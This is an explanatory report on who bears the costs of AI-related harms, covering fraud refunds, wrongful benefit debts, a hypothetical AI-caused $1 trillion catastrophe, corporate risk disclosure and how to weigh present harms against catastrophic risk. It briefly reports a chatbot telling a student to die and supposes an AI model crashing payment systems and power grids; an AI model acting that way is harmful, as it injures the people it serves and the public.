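The first party to lose money from a harm is often not the one that ends up poorer. A shop that loses goods to card fraud can raise its prices, and a government that compensates victims taxes everyone, including the victims. *Cost incidence* refers to who ends up poorer after losses have passed through prices, insurance, wages and taxes. Economists call a cost an *externality* when it falls on people who had no part in the decision and get no compensation. Whoever could have prevented such a cost has less reason to try.

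Tracing incidence takes three steps:

1. Name the first loser and the amount.
2. Follow each transfer, such as a refund, an insurance payment, a higher price, a lower wage or a tax.
3. Record what nobody compensates, including time, health and reputation.

A transfer moves a loss without reducing it, so after each transfer the parties' net losses should still add up to the original loss plus any new costs, such as lawyers' fees. If the total has fallen, the investigator has probably left out someone who bears part of the loss.

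Costs passed on through prices are the hardest to trace. When every firm in a competitive market faces the same extra cost per sale, buyers bear roughly *s*/(*s* + *d*) of it, where *s* and *d* measure how strongly sellers and buyers change their quantities when the price changes. If sellers respond twice as strongly as buyers, buyers bear two thirds. When a loss hits only one firm, its owners pay, because its rivals' prices keep it from raising its own. A single large fraud is therefore likely to cost a bank's shareholders, while a rule that makes every bank refund victims is likely to cost customers something too.

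Some costs also fall on people who were not attacked. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three social costs of AI-aided cyberattacks: direct losses, legal burdens, and spending on insurance and stronger security. A dentist whose insurance premium rises because criminals hacked other dental practices bears part of the insurance cost.

Losses caused by AI agents may not be fully traceable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that places a harmful order. The seller's web page, the software that retrieved it, the model, the permission to buy and the review process that let the order repeat all contributed. Without a record of what the agent decided and did, nobody can divide the loss among the parties responsible, so it tends to stay with whoever first suffered it.

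### A $10,000 fraud

In this hypothetical case, a fraudster with a cloned voice takes $10,000 from a pensioner. Her bank and the fraudster's bank together refund $6,500 and spend $500 handling the claim. They later recover half of this $7,000 cost from customers through higher fees and lower interest on savings.

| Net loss | After the theft | After the refund | After fees rise |
|---|---|---|---|
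| Pensioner | $10,000 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Banks' owners | $0 | $7,000 | $3,500 |
| Banks' customers | $0 | $0 | $3,500 |
| Total | $10,000 | $10,500 | $10,500 |

The table leaves out the pensioner's shame, the month she spent on the phone to her bank, and the company that sold the voice-cloning tool.

The refund rate comes from Britain, where since October 2024 banks have had to refund most victims tricked into sending a payment. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, according to the *APP scams performance report* (2026) from the PSR, the country's payments regulator. Firms may deduct up to £100 and need not refund more than £85,000 per claim.

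Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the share of losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The value of authorised push payment (APP) fraud was about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023. Customers gained about £73 million a year, £39 million from higher refunds and £34 million from avoided losses that banks would not have refunded under the old system. The banks' total refund bill did not change, because the fall in fraud offset the higher refund rate, but they spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration. If they passed all of that on, it would cost each British adult about £1 a year. Most firms seem to have absorbed it so far.

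Moving the loss may also have reduced it. Banks that held fraudsters' accounts now had to pay half, and fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest. The evidence that the rule caused this fall is limited, though, because the rule applied to every firm at once, leaving no comparison group. Some fraud may also have shifted to payments that the rule doesn't cover, such as transfers abroad.

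Refunds still varied widely between firms, from 21% to 94% of losses, partly because firms recorded cases differently and partly because some were stricter about whether the customer had been careless. Refunds also don't undo the distress. In a survey that Frontier Economics cites, 85% of victims reported long-term effects.

American figures for debit cards show how far a burden can move in twelve years. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* reports how merchants, card-issuing banks and cardholders split fraud losses of every kind, with or without AI. Multiplying each share by the total gives the loss per $10,000 spent:

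| Who absorbs the loss | 2011 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | $3.00 | $8.80 |
| Card-issuing banks | $4.70 | $5.00 |
| Cardholders | $0.10 | $3.80 |
| Total | $7.80 | $17.60 |

Total losses more than doubled between 2011 and 2023, but the banks' own loss hardly changed, so their financial incentive to stop fraud barely grew. These figures show only who bears the losses at first. Merchants probably recover part of their $8.80 by charging higher prices, including to customers who pay in cash.

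### A wrongful benefit debt

In a hypothetical case with made-up figures, a welfare agency's software wrongly records that a claimant owes $4,000, and she pays it. She can no longer afford her rent, and moving to a cheaper flat costs her $800. The agency spends $600 on collecting the debt. If she appeals, it spends another $1,400 on the case, loses, and returns the $4,000. The treasury covers half of the agency's $2,000 loss, and the agency covers the rest by cutting caseworkers' hours.

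| | She never appeals | She appeals and wins |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | loses $4,800 | loses $800 |
| Agency | breaks even | loses $1,000 |
| Taxpayers | gain $3,400 | lose $1,000 |
| Combined loss | $1,400 | $2,800 |

Taxpayers are better off if the error stands, so the government has little incentive to look for errors. The combined loss is also twice as high when the agency corrects its mistake, because appeals take staff time. An official who compared only the totals would conclude that the agency should leave the claimant $4,000 poorer. This is the best reason to record who loses as well as how much is lost.

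The agency passes its $1,000 loss on to other claimants, who wait longer for a decision. The software supplier loses nothing in either column unless its contract or a court requires it to pay.

Robodebt is a national-scale example of the second column. Australian taxpayers, including the victims, paid for the refunds and the compensation. In the Dutch childcare case, *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) separates the families' financial losses from an intangible one, unequal treatment. A state can compensate people it treated as suspects because of their nationality, but the money doesn't undo that treatment.

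### A $1 trillion disaster

In the third invented case, an AI model brings down payment systems and power grids in several countries and causes $1 trillion of damage. Investors had valued the model's developer at $600 billion, but most of that was expected profit, which disappears when customers leave. Courts can seize $60 billion in cash, chips and buildings.

| Who pays | Amount | Who ends up poorer |
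|---|---|---|
| Developer | $60 billion | Its shareholders and lenders |
| Developer's insurers | $10 billion | Their owners and, later, their policyholders |
| Victims' own insurers | $130 billion | Mostly policyholders, through higher premiums |
| Governments | $500 billion | Taxpayers: $100 billion now and $400 billion through debt |
| Uninsured people and firms abroad | $300 billion | The same people and firms |

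The developer and its insurers cover 7% of the $1 trillion in damage, which doesn't include deaths. People abroad are in the worst position, because they can't vote for the government that regulates the developer and may have no practical way to sue. Economists dispute how far public debt burdens later generations, who inherit the bonds as well as the obligation to repay them. But later taxpayers who own no bonds do lose, and so does everyone born later if the disaster destroys something irreplaceable.

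The insurance figure is probably generous. Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Insurers were already preparing to exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, according to Jergler (2026) in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, sees these exclusions as a problem for AI's users also, because companies hesitate to adopt what they can't insure.

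The 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident suggests the pattern is realistic. Japanese law made the plant's operator liable without limit but required it to hold only ¥120 billion of cover. By 2023 the government put the total cost at ¥23.4 trillion, nearly 200 times as much. The state advanced most of the compensation, which the operator and other power companies have been repaying, partly out of their customers' electricity bills.

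A contract can limit how much of the loss the responsible company pays, even if it could afford more. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update grounded Delta Air Lines flights. Delta put its loss at about $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike replied that their contract capped its liability at less than $10 million.

### Who is exposed and who could act

In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues had the experts rate the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of actor for each AI risk:

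- developers of general-purpose AI
- developers of specialised AI
- deployers
- infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data
- governance actors, meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies
- users
- "affected stakeholders", who feel the effects of AI decisions indirectly

The vulnerability and responsibility scales both ran from 1 to 5. Vulnerability combined exposure (how much an actor deals with or depends on AI) with sensitivity (how badly the actor would suffer). Responsibility combined an actor's obligation to act, its ability to act and its part in causing the harm.

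Experts rated users and affected stakeholders the most vulnerable, with medians of 4 or 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks. Both kinds of developer typically got 3 or 4, because they face lawsuits, regulators and reputational damage. Infrastructure providers got 2 for most risks, with exceptions such as cyberattacks and environmental harm. Governance actors and developers of general-purpose AI got 4 or 5 for responsibility on most risks, and affected stakeholders got only 2 or 3. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

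Experts agreed far more at the extremes of the vulnerability scale than in the middle. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus using several conditions, including that at least 90% of ratings lay within one point of the median. They found consensus on 81% of "extremely vulnerable" ratings, compared with 14% of "moderately vulnerable" ratings.

The mismatch weakens incentives because safety costs the developer money and mostly benefits other people. If a developer bears a share *b* of an expected loss *L*, a safeguard that prevents the loss pays for itself only if it costs less than *bL*. The developer in the $1 trillion case bears 6% of the damage. A safeguard that costs $20 million and prevents $100 million of expected damage would save that developer only $6 million, so it would not buy the safeguard on financial grounds. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a developer that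 delays a release to add safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't. Managers may still pay for safety out of conscience or pride, but a regulator can't count on that.

This kind of mismatch is normal in other industries. Passengers are the most vulnerable to plane crashes, but manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. Saeri and colleagues point out that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability close the gap in aviation, and that comparable mechanisms for AI are new or missing.

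Not every panellist wanted to put the burden on developers. One argued that a manufacturer held responsible for knife crime would make blunt knives, while determined criminals would switch to clubs. The analogy fits a fraudster, who misuses the tool, better than a claimant, who never used it. Another panellist thought the panel placed too little responsibility on infrastructure providers, which decide which models and bias checks their customers can get and at what price.

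The ratings are opinions and do not measure anyone's share of the harm. A 4 does not mean twice the harm of a 2, and a single score for responsibility does not show whether an expert meant that an actor could help, should help or had caused the problem. More data might settle disputes about vulnerability but not all disputes about responsibility, which are partly moral.

### What companies tell their investors

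Companies registered with the US securities regulator must disclose *material* risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Under this standard, called *financial materiality*, companies must disclose risks to other people only when those risks matter to investors. Its defenders argue that investors' interests cover harms to outsiders well enough, because those harms lead to fines, lawsuits or lost sales for the company. *Impact materiality* would require companies to disclose risks to the people they affect, even if those risks never cost the company anything. *Double materiality* means requiring both kinds of disclosure.

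Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested the argument on AI in *Whose Risks Count?* They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and sorted both into the 24 risk types of the MIT repository. For 1,901 incidents, a company that had provided or deployed the AI system had made filings both before and after the incident. They checked whether either filing mentioned the incident's type of risk.

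In half of the 1,901 incidents (950), the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next report. Companies disclosed the risk both before and after in 845 cases, only afterwards in 99, and only before in 7. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, and Alphabet disclosed no matching risk in its reports before or after.

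The pattern depends strongly on the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the risk types of 67% of "system failures", in which a system makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They disclosed those of only 2% of "social system harms", which damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Older incidents raise most of the averages, though:

| Incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed | All years | Recent incidents |
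|---|---|---|
| System failures | 33% | 19% (2024–26) |
| Demeaning or discriminatory portrayals of groups | 60% | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 98% | 96% (since 2024) |
| All matched incidents | 50% | 26% (first half of 2026) |

Disclosure has therefore improved greatly except where the harm falls on society at large. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that this is because discrimination and privacy violations have identifiable victims who can complain or sue, while a degraded news supply has no particular victim who could. Fraud also fits this explanation. In 42% of fraud incidents, companies never disclosed the risk type. Many of these incidents involved scam advertisements that hurt the platform's users but rarely the platform, which US law largely shields from liability for what others post.

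Filings that mention an incident may also contain little information about victims. In 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents of unsafe or unreliable AI systems, the company was the only harmed party named in the relevant passages. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents.

Language models did most of the sorting. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every incident, and a smaller model relabelled a sample. Both models could make the same mistakes, so the human checks matter more. Opus and a human coder had a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 filing passages, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For 89 of 94 incidents with disclosed risks, the matching passage described the kind of harm that occurred. Almost half of those passages were very general, such as Microsoft's remark that "AI algorithms may be flawed", so a stricter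 test would have found less disclosure.

The 2% figure is less robust than the gap between social system harms and system failures. Using seven broad categories instead of 24 narrow ones lowered the share of social system harms that companies never disclosed from 98% to 58%, compared with 33% for system failures. The broad categories are too loose, because they count a warning about chatbot errors as a warning about damage to public information. Chance doesn't explain the gap. Shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents would have produced prior disclosure for 29% of social system harms, but the actual figure was 1%.

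The study covers what companies disclosed, not what they paid, so an undisclosed incident may have cost the company nothing or may have led to a cost it did not disclose. A harm that ruins a small newspaper can also be immaterial to a company as large as Alphabet, so a missing disclosure does not prove that anyone broke the law. The databases also rely on news coverage, and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the regulator. OpenAI, which was outside the sample, was linked to more incidents than any company in it except Alphabet.

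### Who pays for which harm

The matrix below combines the traced cases with the evidence on each kind of harm. Its entries are judgements about who ends up bearing the costs under current rules.

| | Wrongful decisions | Fewer jobs for beginners | Fraud | Sexual deepfakes | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | Most of the loss if they don't appeal | Lost pay and experience | Whatever banks don't refund | Nearly all of it, little of it financial | Lives, health and uninsured property |
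| Deployers | Little, unless a court or regulator steps in | A gain from lower wage bills | Large costs for banks that must refund | Fines and blocked services for platforms | Severe losses if their own systems fail |
| Developers | Little so far, with *Mobley v. Workday* as a test | A gain from sales | Very little | Some, as in the Grok case | Up to everything they own |
| Infrastructure providers | Almost nothing | A gain from sales | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Damaged equipment and lost customers |
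| Insurers | Some legal claims | Almost nothing | Some business losses | Almost nothing | Up to the limits of their policies |
| Taxpayers | Refunds and compensation by public agencies | Benefits and lost tax revenue | Policing | Policing and support for victims | Probably the largest financial share |
| Later generations | Effects on victims' children | Possibly lower lifetime earnings in families | Little | Little | Debt and permanent losses |

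Developers pay when an identifiable claimant has a clear legal right. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors, about $3,000 per book, and its insurance did not cover the whole amount, according to Sellers. The company's prospectus also disclosed an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission and rising costs for insuring its directors.

Such costs can change how companies behave. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois, and that Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in 2023. They attribute these changes to pressure from courts, regulators and the press, not to anything the companies had told investors.

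Anthropic's prospectus also discloses that the company has given uncapped indemnities, promises to cover another party's losses without limit. An indemnity normally protects whoever signed the contract. A business customer with good lawyers can negotiate one, but the pensioner has no contract with the company whose software cloned her grandson's voice.

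## How to weigh frequent harms against rare catastrophes

Suppose a government has $100 million to spend on one of two hypothetical programs. A fraud unit would address a harm that happens every day, and would almost certainly save victims $150 million over five years. A testing laboratory would look for dangerous abilities in new AI models, making a catastrophe that may never happen slightly less likely over the same period. Comparing the two requires a common unit, and reasonable people disagree about how to define one.

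### Expected loss

The usual starting point is expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of losing $100 billion has an expected loss of $1 billion, the same as a certain loss of $1 billion.

For a spending decision, the only part of a loss that matters is the part a measure would prevent. If a measure lowers the probability of a loss L from p₀ to p₁, its benefit is (p₀ − p₁)L. Suppose fraud costs a country $10 billion a year and another harm costs $500 million. If the best available programme against fraud would prevent 1% of it, and a programme against the other harm would prevent half, the first would save $100 million and the second $250 million, even though fraud costs twenty times as much.

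### Distributional weights

A loss of $1,000 hurts a cleaner more than a surgeon. Economists can allow for this by multiplying each loss by a weight:

weight = (average income ÷ victim's income)^η

The exponent η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 0, all dollars count equally. The British Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending uses 1.3.

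| Victim's income | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the average | 4 | 6.1 | 16 |
| Half the average | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| The average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

Weights can reverse a decision. In the invented case of the $4,000 benefit debt, the combined loss was $1,400 if the claimant never appealed and $2,800 if she appealed and won, so the totals favoured leaving the error alone. If she has half the average income, everyone else in the case has the average, and η is 1.3, the weighted loss is about $8,400 when the error stands and $4,000 when the agency corrects it. Any weight above 1.35 makes correction the better result.

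Some economists would leave out distributional weights and use taxes and benefits to address inequality, because a programme that spends $2 to save a poor person $1 is worse than giving that person the $2. This advice is sound where the government actually hands over the money, but it seldom does so for the particular people a faulty system has harmed. When a benefits agency wrongly cuts someone off, the harm comes from the part of government that was supposed to help them.

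If the fraud unit's victims have half the average income, its $150 million counts as about $369 million.

### A worked example from the Delphi study

For the laboratory, the best available figures come from the panel of specialists that Saeri and colleagues questioned. The panel put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years at 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with pragmatic mitigations, a reduction of 9.5 percentage points.

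At the study's financial threshold for a catastrophe, $100 billion, that fall is worth $9.5 billion. Under the same assumptions about AI, it is worth $950 billion at the study's threshold of a million deaths, valued at $10 million each.

The panel imagined efforts by governments and organisations in general, so no single laboratory could claim the whole fall. Suppose this one achieves a hundredth of it, or 0.095 points, and that a catastrophe would hit people with average incomes:

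| Assumptions | Benefit of the fraud unit | Benefit of the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| No weights, catastrophe costs $100 billion | $150 million | $95 million |
| Weights, catastrophe costs $100 billion | $369 million | $95 million |
| Weights, catastrophe kills a million people | $369 million | $9,500 million |
| The same, but the panel's figures are ten times too high | $369 million | $950 million |

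The choice of threshold for a catastrophe affects this comparison more than the weights or a tenfold error in the probabilities. To match the fraud unit, the laboratory would have to achieve about 1/26 of the panel's figure for the fall in probability if a catastrophe costs $100 billion, but only 1/2,600 if it kills a million people. The smaller fraction is a change in probability of about 1 in 27,000. No experiment could detect that, so the case for the laboratory has to depend on explaining how its tests would stop a dangerous release.

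The value of a life is also debatable. Ten million dollars is an American figure, and Chevalier (2025) notes in *Existential AI risk* that European estimates are about half as large. But even at $1 million a life, a million deaths would count ten times as much as the financial threshold.

The panel's figures also show why total risk is a poor guide to spending. The risk from competition between developers or states started at 16.6%, lower than the risk from dangerous capabilities, but mitigation reduced it by almost as much, to 7%. The risk from inequality and unemployment was still 11% after mitigation. A high remaining risk may justify looking for better measures, but it doesn't justify spending more on those the panel had in mind.

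### Uncertain probabilities

Someone who maximises expected value needs only the average of the credible probabilities. If half the experts put the probability of catastrophe at 20% and half put it at 0.2%, the average is 10.1%, which depends almost entirely on the first group. Replacing 0.2% with zero would lower the average only to 10%. Whom we count as an expert can therefore affect the result more than the exact estimates of those who think catastrophe is unlikely.

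*Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of slides by the Federal Reserve economist Danial Lashkari (2025), raises an alternative for people who dislike unknown odds. They assume the least favourable plausible probability for each option, then choose the option that does best on that assumption. This rule favours the laboratory if the doubt is about the size of the risk. With a 20% chance of a million deaths, removing a hundredth of the risk is worth $20 billion. But if the doubt is about whether the laboratory's tests work at all, the worst case is that they achieve nothing, and the rule favours the fraud unit.

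### Irreversible losses

When a loss would be permanent, waiting for information can be better than acting now, even if acting now has a positive expected value. Suppose an AI model has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case it would bring $20 billion in benefits if released now or $18 billion if released next year. It has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it would do $100 billion of permanent damage and bring no benefits. Releasing it now has an expected value of $8 billion (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100). But if a year of study would reveal whether the model is dangerous, waiting and releasing it only if it is safe has an expected value of $16.2 billion (0.9 × 18).

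If people could repair the damage for $5 billion, immediate release would be worth $17.5 billion and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting would also be a mistake if nobody learned anything from the year of study. Delay therefore makes sense only if the damage would be permanent and there is a realistic plan for learning something in the meantime.

Everyday harms can be permanent too, as when a false benefit debt costs a family its home.

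### Future people

Most catastrophes on the panel's scale would barely affect people born in 2150. The world recovers from $100 billion losses, and it has recovered from wars and epidemics that killed far more than a million people. Extinction or a permanent dictatorship, by contrast, would deprive everyone who might have lived afterwards of life or freedom.

How much future losses count depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3% a year, a loss a century from now counts for about a twentieth of the same loss today, and at 1% it counts for more than a third. Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now, generally refuse to discount people's welfare merely because they live later. If there could be billions of future people and their welfare is not discounted, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost anything else.

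In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base their catastrophe policy on the longtermist argument, because it would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They say governments don't need it, because standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than they do now.

### Four ethical positions

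The steps so far fit most easily with *maximising expected value*, which allows enough of any one kind of loss to outweigh any other. A government makes such trade-offs through its budget even if it refuses to state them, and this method makes them explicit. The method is weak when enormous losses have very small probabilities, because a guess about the seventh decimal place of a probability can then outweigh a harm that is happening to a hundred thousand people.

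*Priority to the worse off* is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly. Distributional weights capture only the part of this that concerns money. The view seems to favour a claimant who can't pay rent over a developer's shareholders, but it doesn't reliably favour preventing present harms over preventing catastrophes. A pandemic would probably kill poor people at higher rates than rich ones, and people who die young are among the worst off.

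A third position is that people have *rights that nobody may trade away*. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) defend it in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group. They argue that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights, and that sums over future generations favour moral views that are easy to quantify. On this view, an agency may not keep refusing valid claims in order to pay for a laboratory, however good it is.

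Loi and colleagues also object that the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from polling people about something that has never happened, rather than from repeated trials, as with coin throws. They suspect that longtermists neglect dangers with long causal chains, such as rights violations that erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a threat, but admit that showing this bias would take further research.

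Much of the rights argument is persuasive as a limit on what an agency may do to people, but it is less helpful for dividing a budget. People killed in a preventable attack had rights too, and a government can't reduce every risk to zero. A rights view works best as a minimum. Everyone assessed by a system would get notice, reasons and a way to correct errors, whatever the expected values are, and the government would use expected values to decide how to spend the remaining money.

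*Precaution* means acting against a serious danger before anyone has proved it. Saeri and colleagues point out that under many risk-governance frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable and would probably trigger mandatory measures to reduce it. But precautions carry their own dangers. Delaying an AI system that detects cancer could lead to deaths, so a rule against every unproven danger would forbid both releasing the system and delaying it. Precaution is a clearer guide when the possible harm is permanent, someone can explain how it would happen, and the measure against it is cheap.

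People who hold any of the four positions can support modest measures, such as telling claimants that software judged them or making developers report serious incidents. They disagree more about large measures, where protecting against a catastrophe means leaving identifiable people without a remedy.

### Jones's estimate

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asked how much people alive today should spend for their own sake, leaving out future generations. During Covid-19, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk. Many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large.

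In Jones's model, people choose how much to consume and how much to spend on lowering a one-time risk of extinction. The March 2025 version has these main assumptions:

- Without any spending, the chance of extinction is 1%, and the danger comes after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk. A whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- An American life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.
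- Future generations count for nothing.

Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises the figure to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including extinction risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, typically because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

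Spending 15.8% of GDP a year is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. Over ten years, it adds up to almost 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per American at $85,000 of GDP per person. In return, each person's risk of death falls by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to include only one year of the sacrifice, although the spending lasts ten. With all ten years counted, the baseline assumptions justify no spending, and the initial risk would have to exceed roughly 2.4% to justify any.

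This weakens the headline figure more than the general argument. If a $1 billion programme lowered Americans' chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, it would save 3,400 lives on average, worth $34 billion. The important question for policy is how much the first few billion dollars would achieve, and Jones assumes an answer without data on actual programmes. Jones also models a single average person, so the estimate doesn't account for how much harder it is for a poor household to give up a sixth of its income.

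Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk of extinction but doubts that governments value this as Jones does. Jones treats the loss of everyone as the sum of individual deaths and values each death using figures from car safety and similar policies, where the country that pays gets the benefit. But protection against extinction helps every country, including those that pay nothing.

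Chevalier uses asteroids as a test case. The United States has spent at most about $3 billion on a programme that lowered the chance of an asteroid killing its population by roughly 12 in a million over ten years. That saves about 4,100 lives on average and costs $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the value Jones would use. Americans like the programme, and only 9% of adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA shouldn't do this work. Chevalier suggests that voters may find such small probabilities hard to judge, or may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths.

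Government spending is weak evidence of how much governments should spend, since they also neglect risks that voters would want them to reduce. The point about other countries is harder to answer, because a state pays the full cost of its safety research but shares the benefit, and a state that slows its own developers may simply lose business to others.

Lashkari adds that an existential catastrophe need not involve deaths, and lists mass unemployment and concentrated economic and political power as possibilities. A value per life cannot be used to estimate the monetary cost of either. As a benchmark, he puts current US spending on climate change at about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP in his slides.

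### The claim that catastrophe crowds out present harms

Many critics think talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar* responds to it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. That article objects to both sides of the debate, arguing that neither describes the harms facing the global South well.

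Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out in two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they promote self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

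The conclusion follows from the two premises, but Swoboda and colleagues reject most of both. Against the first, they attribute the rise in investment to ChatGPT, which would also explain why people began to worry more. They add that executives dominate policy debates in many industries and usually play risks down. Against the second, they argue that stricter rules for today's systems may also reduce future dangers, so attention to either need not come at the other's expense. They concede there may be some trade-offs. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk.

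Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the opposing case in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch. Tobacco companies fought regulation by asking for more research on known harms, and he thinks AI companies fight it by talking about future harms. By his account, official documents, such as one from the European Commission in 2021, listed no risk of societal collapse. In September 2023 the Commission's president adopted the language of extinction, praised voluntary rules moments later, and within months was pushing to weaken the AI Act. The sequence is suggestive, but companies had ordinary commercial reasons to lobby against the Act, which still became law with its rules on hiring, credit and education.

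### Evidence from public opinion

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

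Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcomes were, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the ratings, compared with the control group:

| Rating | Experiment | Change | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
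| The same | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of immediate risks (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not (p = 0.051) |
| The same | Third | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without consistently making them less worried about present harms. Participants in every group thought immediate risks more likely than existential ones. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment suggests that the headlines distracted people from present harms. It deserves some attention because it was larger than the other changes, though it was measured on a longer scale. It did not recur in the larger third experiment.

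Ratings like these cannot show what happens to budgets. A participant can give both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a ministry that gives one unit another $10 million has to find the money somewhere, and a legislative committee has a fixed number of hearing days. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines read once, while the critics are worried about years of lobbying, conferences and grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open its effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To test that, researchers would need records of how committees and funders divided their time and money before and after concern about catastrophe grew.

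### Evidence from policy, search interest and funding

The available records of legislators' attention mostly count against the claim. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by AI committees in US states with research on how people interact with computers. None of the committee reports covered AI pursuing its own goals, compared with 48% of the research papers. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, even though it came out at the height of public debate about extinction.

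Swoboda and colleagues also cite California, where in 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models, and signed several bills on deepfakes. Later events have weakened that example. California has since enacted SB 53, the EU has postponed its rules for hiring and credit while keeping the dates for frontier models, and Colorado has dropped its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. This is roughly what the critics predicted. But the official reasons were late standards, compliance costs and overregulation, and companies would have raised the same complaints even without any talk of extinction.

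Google searches show little sign that attention to existential risk distracts people from present harms. Searches about algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after existential risk became prominent in spring 2023. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by about 0.3 standard deviations, but searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose by about the same amount. Searches for most other topics hardly changed. These are correlations over less than two years, and other news could have driven them. News coverage leans towards present harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that it concentrates on misuse, misinformation, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.

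Funding is more lopsided. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports a gift of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. But that was more than double its 2021 grant, which covered five years. In November 2023, ten American foundations also promised over $200 million for work on present harms.

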